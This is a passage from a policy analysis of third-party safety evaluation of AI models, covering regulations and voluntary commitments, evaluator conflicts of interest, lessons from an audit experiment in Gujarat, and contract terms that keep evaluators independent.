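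Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards increase spending on safety, but that strict ones reduce profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. In an earlier model with one provider and one customer company, weak standards could even reduce safety, but this doesn't happen in Tsoy's model. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophes, and it assumes companies buy safety directly. It therefore supports minimum standards in general better than it supports a requirement to hire outside evaluators.

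### What laws and commitments required by December 2026

Very few rules force a developer to have its model evaluated, let alone by an outsider. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, six of which are binding law. Only two of those six impose an evaluation on the model's developer, one in the European Union's AI Act and one in South Korea's framework law. Across all 136 provisions, developers most commonly assess themselves. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) concludes that independent evaluation still depends on the goodwill of a few large companies.

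The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than the Act. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, signatories must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models in addition to their own testing. The code is voluntary, but Brundage and colleagues say that a developer that signs and follows it is presumed to comply with the Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers can also show compliance in other ways, and that the European Commission can enforce the Act's rules on these models from 2 August 2026.

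Most small developers fall outside this part of the code. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers only general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category based on the capabilities of the most advanced models. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a covered signatory can skip the outside evaluation if its model is comparably safe to one that has already met the code's standards, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts.

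Neither exception depends on the size of the company, though a small developer is more likely to need the second because the first requires detailed knowledge of the model used for comparison. The code presumes that a developer has this knowledge of its own earlier models, but a developer that uses another company's model only over the internet may not have it. The Act sets a lower limit on some fines for small and medium-sized companies, but this doesn't excuse them from an evaluation. Many of its penalties have two limits, a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, and *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that the lower one applies to companies with fewer than 250 staff that also meet a financial test.

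Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It followed *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom had requested and which recommended a policy of "trust but verify". The text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", but expressly does not require any developer to hire one. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a companion law, AB 1405, requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not carry out audits the law covers.

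SB 813 may still create some demand through the courts. If someone sues a developer for harm, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is a weak reason to buy a test, because a model is unlikely to pass and then prove unsafe. For the developer at 5% that bears $30m of the loss, the chance of this is only 1%, so a pass would have to reduce its damages by $25m to make the $0.5m test worth buying. A customer could also make the test worth buying by offering $0.29m in extra profit for a pass, because the developer has an 86.5% chance of earning it.

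At the federal level, the main commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the accord, each company should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee all three. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements.

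In early December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord places no obligations on small developers, but evaluators may become harder to find if six very rich companies hire from the same small field at once.

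The accord and the Californian laws both focus on a company's controls, so a developer may be able to satisfy a customer or an official with a report that reveals little about the model, as with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Suppose a customer would accept either a $60,000 audit of controls or the $0.5m test, which costs $0.44m more. For the developer at 5% that bears $30m of the loss, the test provides information worth $0.25m, so it will choose the audit. If it bore the whole $90m, the information would be worth $2.65m, and it would choose the test unless a flag would make it lose a very large contract.

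## Paying an evaluator without biasing the result

An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to play down what it finds. Suppose the evaluator in the running example keeps quiet about half of the unsafe models it catches. Its detection rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4 while its false alarm rate stays at 0.1, so the peak value of the test falls from $6.3m to $2.7m.

For a developer with a starting risk estimate of 5%, the evaluation's value falls from $2.65m to $0.85m, still more than the $0.5m price. For a developer whose estimate starts at 30%, a pass no longer justifies a release, but the developer doesn't know that, so it releases the model after a pass and loses $9.9m on average.

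An evaluator usually can't tell which of its flags are false alarms. If it dropped half of all its flags at random, its detection rate and false alarm rate would both halve, and the test would keep exactly half its value for any developer at or below the 10% threshold. The test's peak value would then be $3.15m. It falls as low as $2.7m only if the evaluator hides its most convincing findings and still reports the doubtful ones, perhaps to look thorough.

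### The next contract

A developer that wants the result only for its own decision has no reason to punish an evaluator for flagging a problem, since it is paying to find problems. But the person who hires the evaluator may be the manager whose launch is at stake, or the developer may mainly want a report to show customers. The evaluator often won't know which of these situations it is in.

Suppose the evaluator earns $0.1m in profit on each yearly contract, and the developer renews 90% of the time after a pass and 40% of the time after a flag. If the evaluator passes every later model, it can expect an average of nine more contracts after a pass this year, compared with four after a flag. The flag therefore costs it $0.5m in profit. If being caught hiding a flag would cost it $5m, reporting the flag is more profitable only when the chance of being caught is above 10%.

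Besides contracts, Tech Policy Press lists other ties to the developer, such as owning shares in it, receiving bonuses linked to its performance and hoping for a job there. Its main example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing the company's accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, for more than $5bn, and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator hoping for such an offer would risk far more than one contract by writing a harsh report. Accenture is a large customer of Anthropic as well as its evaluator, so it also has business at stake beyond its evaluation work.

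### Shopping for a pass

A developer can bias the published result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose it orders the test from three independent evaluators and publishes one pass. An unsafe model with a 20% chance of passing a single test has a 49% chance of passing at least one of the three. If the model had a 5% chance of being unsafe before testing, a customer who thinks the developer ordered only one test will put that chance at 1.2% after seeing the pass, when it is 2.5%.

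The developer sees all three results, so it doesn't fool itself this way. But if many developers look for the evaluator most likely to pass them, lenient evaluators will get more work and strict ones will struggle, even if nobody falsifies a result.

### Paying for findings

Paying an evaluator for each problem it finds removes its reason to hide problems but gives it a reason to exaggerate them. Suppose this raises the detection rate slightly, from 0.8 to 0.85, but raises the false alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.3. For a developer whose model has a 5% chance of being unsafe, the value of the test falls from $2.65m to about $0.98m. If the chance is 30%, the value falls only from $0.9m to $0.85m, because the developer would hold the model back without a passing result, and fewer unsafe models now pass. Paying per finding is therefore better suited to developers that would hold their models back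 without a test than to those that would launch anyway.

The developer can limit exaggeration by paying only for findings that someone else can reproduce. This works well for a jailbreak, which either gets a forbidden answer or doesn't, but is harder to apply to a judgement that a model seems inclined to deceive.

Staged testing creates a similar incentive. In the earlier plan for a developer at 30%, the developer orders five more tests, worth $2.5m, if the first two disagree. An evaluator hired for both rounds therefore earns most by making the first two disagree. The developer can avoid this by naming a different evaluator for the second round before the first begins.

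### Free credits and access

An evaluator that refuses fees may still depend on the developer. METR, for example, is funded by donations but relies on AI companies for access and free credits. Access may matter more than money to an evaluator that exists to examine the most advanced models, because donors cannot replace lost access.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't be a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants would generally count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they audit.

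METR has nevertheless published criticism of Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that a section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the sample size and questions of a survey of how people used the model, which the section partly relied on. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These reviews are good evidence that depending on a developer for access doesn't completely prevent an evaluator from criticizing it. They don't show whether METR would have been harsher with guaranteed access, or what would happen if a finding threatened a major launch.

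An evaluator has less to fear from losing a developer's goodwill if it can do useful work without it. Buck of Redwood Research says on the LessWrong forum that losing official relationships with AI developers would be disappointing for Redwood but would not threaten its existence.

Donations can create a weaker form of dependence. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of the non-profit's 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations as of November 2026. METR refuses such donations, whereas Transluce publishes their share of its revenue and bars staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems.

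### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The strongest field evidence on paying auditors comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

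The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new audit system and left the other 240 under the usual one. The new system made several changes at once. Plants were assigned auditors at random instead of choosing them, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent engineers visited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

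Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter in the air, but the engineers' readings showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Even if every violation they reported was real, the auditors caught only about one in eight violations. An AI evaluator with that detection rate and no false alarms would have a peak value of about $1.1m in the running example.

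Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors. In response, the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A developer that copied only the fixed fee, for example, might get much less of the benefit.

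### What carries over to AI

Many AI evaluators work under the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, in which the client chooses and pays the inspector. But there are reasons to expect AI evaluators to behave better. Several are non-profits that exist to warn people about AI, and a developer testing for its own benefit wants the truth more than a plant owner who needs a certificate.

Re-checking is harder in AI. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the reading with a legal limit, but there is no agreed limit for most dangerous behaviour in AI models. Buck distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence, and the first is easier to check. A second team can rerun a hacking test and compare scores, but two honest experts might disagree about whether the evidence as a whole makes a model safe enough.

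Random assignment is also difficult with so few evaluators. A specialist in biological risk can't run a hacking test, so the assignment would have to be random among evaluators qualified for the job, and sometimes there may be only one.

A fund or regulator could imitate the repeat readings by sending an evaluator models with planted faults, disguised as ordinary jobs. With 20 models, an honest evaluator with an 80% detection rate would report at least 13 of the faults about 97% of the time. An evaluator with the same detection rate that hid half of the faults it found would report that many only 2% of the time. But 20 jobs at $0.5m each would cost $10m. With only five, the dishonest evaluator would still report at least three faults about 32% of the time. Rerunning a random sample of the tasks in a real evaluation is cheaper, though it wouldn't reveal faults that the evaluator's tasks never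 covered.

The frequency of re-checks matters as well as their accuracy. The evaluator that would lose $0.5m by raising a flag and $5m if caught hiding one would report honestly only if the chance of being caught was above 10%. If a re-check uncovers a hidden flag half the time, the fund has to re-check more than one job in five.

Secret test questions don't necessarily make results more trustworthy. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. Language models made the organisations' monthly decisions in some runs, and fixed rules made them in others. Keeping a test's questions and scoring weights private, rather than public, narrowed the gap between a model's scores and its customers' satisfaction in most cases, but widened it in a few. One reason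 for caution about secrecy is that the simulated developers gradually work out from their own scores what a test rewards.

That comparison is about how tests are designed and doesn't measure how payment changes an evaluator's behaviour. Dave and colleagues list the effect of evaluator independence on the market among the questions that are hard to study through theory or observation. They treat their results as hypotheses to test in the real world, so the Gujarat experiment is still much better evidence about payment.

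### Who pays, who chooses and who can publish

Most proposals for protecting evaluators change who pays them, but a developer that doesn't pay can still influence the result if it chooses the evaluator or controls the report.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who controls publication | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | Developer | Developer | Usually the developer | The evaluator wants repeat business |
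| Evaluator refuses fees | Donors, with credits from the developer | Developer and evaluator must both agree | Evaluator, subject to redactions | The developer can withdraw access |
| Pooled fund | Developers together | Fund | Depends on the fund's rules | Large contributors may influence the fund |
| Government testing | Taxpayers | Government | Government, subject to secrecy agreements | Political pressure, and refusal of access if testing is voluntary |
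| Licensed verifiers | Developer | Usually the developer, from an approved list | Depends on the law | Verifiers may compete on leniency |
| Insurer | Insurer, out of premiums | Insurer | Usually the insurer and developer | The insurer may be too strict or bear too little of the loss |

The pooled fund proposed in Tech Policy Press comes closest to the Gujarat system, because the fund would both select and pay the assessors. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10m to $50m for the largest companies in 2025 by the proposal's estimate. The fund would also rotate assessors after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference.

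A small developer that spends $2m on equipment would contribute only $1,000 at that rate. The fund would have to decide whether to spend $0.5m testing that developer's model or put the money towards testing a more dangerous one. The developer couldn't count on getting an evaluation, so a pooled fund might solve the conflict of interest but not the shortage of evaluations.

Government payment has the same difficulty with queues. It does remove the evaluator's hope of repeat business from the developer, and a public institute can work for years without charging the developers it tests. But a government that wants its national AI companies to succeed, or is a large customer of theirs, may not welcome bad news about them.

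### The case for and against licensed verifiers

Under another proposal, the state sets safety outcomes and licenses private organisations to certify that developers achieve them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets" and describes a similar proposal by Dean Ball. Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand AI systems less well than developers do, and that fixed rules can't keep pace with the technology. They say private verifiers are closer to the technology, and that competition should push them to improve their methods.

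According to AI Frontiers, the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not shield it entirely.

AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically select and pay the verifiers under these schemes, so competition could reward the least demanding verifier. A licence alone doesn't prevent this, as it didn't in Gujarat, where auditors also needed the state's approval.

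The threat of losing its licence could deter a verifier from being lenient, but only if the state can detect leniency, and that may be slow when serious accidents are rare. If 5% of a verifier's clients have unsafe models and it misses 60% of them instead of 20%, the share of its clients that release an unsafe model rises from 1% to 3%. With 20 clients a year, that means about one unsafe release every 20 months instead of one every five years, and the state would notice them all only if each caused visible harm.

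A better reply is to keep licensing verifiers but stop developers from choosing their own. The state could assign each developer a qualified verifier, collect the fee and re-check a sample of the work, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Because verifiers would no longer compete for clients, they would lose some of the pressure to improve that supporters want from a market. The state could restore part of it by giving more work to verifiers whose results are confirmed by the re-checks.

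AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance, under which insurers risk their own capital on their risk assessments. The running example shows why this could work. Suppose an insurer covers the full $90m loss from a model with a 5% starting risk, and the developer releases the model only if it passes. Expected claims are $0.9m if the evaluator reports honestly and $2.7m if it hides half of the true flags. An insurer that chooses the evaluator can therefore expect to save $1.8m by choosing an honest one.

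The insurer's interests still differ from the developer's, because the insurer doesn't share the profit from a good launch. It would prefer the strict test described earlier, which catches 95% of unsafe models but flags 30% of safe ones. Compared with the original test, this saves the insurer $0.675m in claims and costs the developer $1.9m in lost launches. Competition between insurers should reduce this bias, since a developer can switch to one with better terms. If the policy pays out at most $20m, hidden flags cost the insurer only $0.4m, so it has less reason to pay for an honest test.

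### What embedded evaluators may publish

An evaluator that can publish its findings is harder to pressure, because the developer can't suppress an unwelcome report. The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made with embedded evaluators in late 2026 show how much freedom to publish large developers have been willing to allow.

Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what the six METR staff working in its offices publish. The company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says some information about its safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it prefers to show the information to evaluators and have them publish reasoned conclusions.

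A developer can redact much of the evidence in an evaluation report while leaving its conclusion intact. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, and published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

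Redactions had mattered much less earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that it identified every omission important to its conclusions. Buck notes that METR deliberately made the companies very hard to compare in that report. Companies may share more when readers can't use the information to rank them, but customers then learn less about any one company.

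Transluce has published its terms with OpenAI in unusual detail. It takes no fee, and OpenAI pays for computing. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full version of the report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

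Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, rule out redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which address bias from the hope of a later job as well as from present income.

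Anthropic's evaluators have wider access under the published terms, since Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. The two companies' redaction rights look more alike, and both companies let evaluators say that redactions have affected a report. This gives readers some warning when a conclusion rests on evidence they can't see. The ban on publishing results about internal models is a more serious restriction, because those models may include the most capable ones.

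Evaluators also have to decide how to treat a developer that withholds access. Buck points out that if they make their best guess, a developer with unusually bad results is better off hiding them. If they assume the worst, the developer can tell its staff and customers that the evaluator doesn't know what is going on. Some Google DeepMind staff reportedly found a public scorecard less credible after it marked Google down for disclosing little about its security. Publishing the list of refused requests lets readers draw their own conclusions.

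### Terms for a small developer's contract

A small developer can't create a pooled fund or assign evaluators at random, but it can write a contract that removes many of the evaluator's incentives to bias the result.

| Term to ask for | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Full payment on delivery of the report, whatever it concludes | The evaluator softens its findings to make sure it gets paid |
| A different evaluator for any second round, named in advance | The evaluator produces an alarming or split result to win more work |
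| A written test plan, with the cut-off for a flag, before testing starts | Either side moves the cut-off after seeing the score |
| All scores, failed runs and test records, as well as the verdict | The evaluator leaves out inconvenient results |
| The right to have another evaluator rerun a random sample of tasks | The evaluator hides flags because it expects no one to check |
| Credits and access guaranteed until the report is finished | The developer's staff cut off an evaluator that is finding problems |
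| Disclosure of other income, shares and job talks, with a cooling-off period | The evaluator protects another interest in the developer |
| Delivery to the chief executive or board as well as the product team | A manager buries a report that threatens a launch |
| A list of every evaluation of this model that the developer has ordered | The developer publishes only its most favourable report |
| The evaluator's right to publish its conclusions and say what the developer removed or refused | The developer suppresses the report or makes thin evidence look strong |

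Several of these terms restrain the developer. They still benefit a developer that expects to show the report to others, because customers have more reason to believe an evaluator that the developer couldn't silence. A developer that wants the result only for its own use can leave out the publication terms and keep the rest.

The evaluator's right to publish needs two limits. The developer should have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to repair a fault before the evaluator publishes it, since a detailed account of a working jailbreak would help attackers. The developer should also be able to remove trade secrets and dangerous instructions, but the contract should define both in advance. A right to remove anything non-public would cover almost everything in an evaluation of an unreleased model.

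Some of this may already be routine for evaluators that work to a common standard. Transluce follows AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum. Dave and colleagues describe these conditions as covering model access, recusal and pay that depends on the outcome. Under its own rules, Apollo Research recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organisation it is evaluating and refuses work that would misrepresent its results.

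These safeguards are worth paying for. Suppose the developer at 5% thinks its evaluator has an even chance of hiding half of its true flags. The average detection rate is then 0.6, and the test is worth $1.75m instead of $2.65m. Terms that removed this risk entirely would be worth up to $0.9m to the developer. Paying a second evaluator $50,000 to rerun a sample of tasks would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of hidden flags from 50% to below about 47%.

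Because evaluators are scarce, a small developer may not get every term it wants. It should insist on at least the complete test records. The evaluator can easily supply them, and another expert can check them later if the developer begins to doubt the result.
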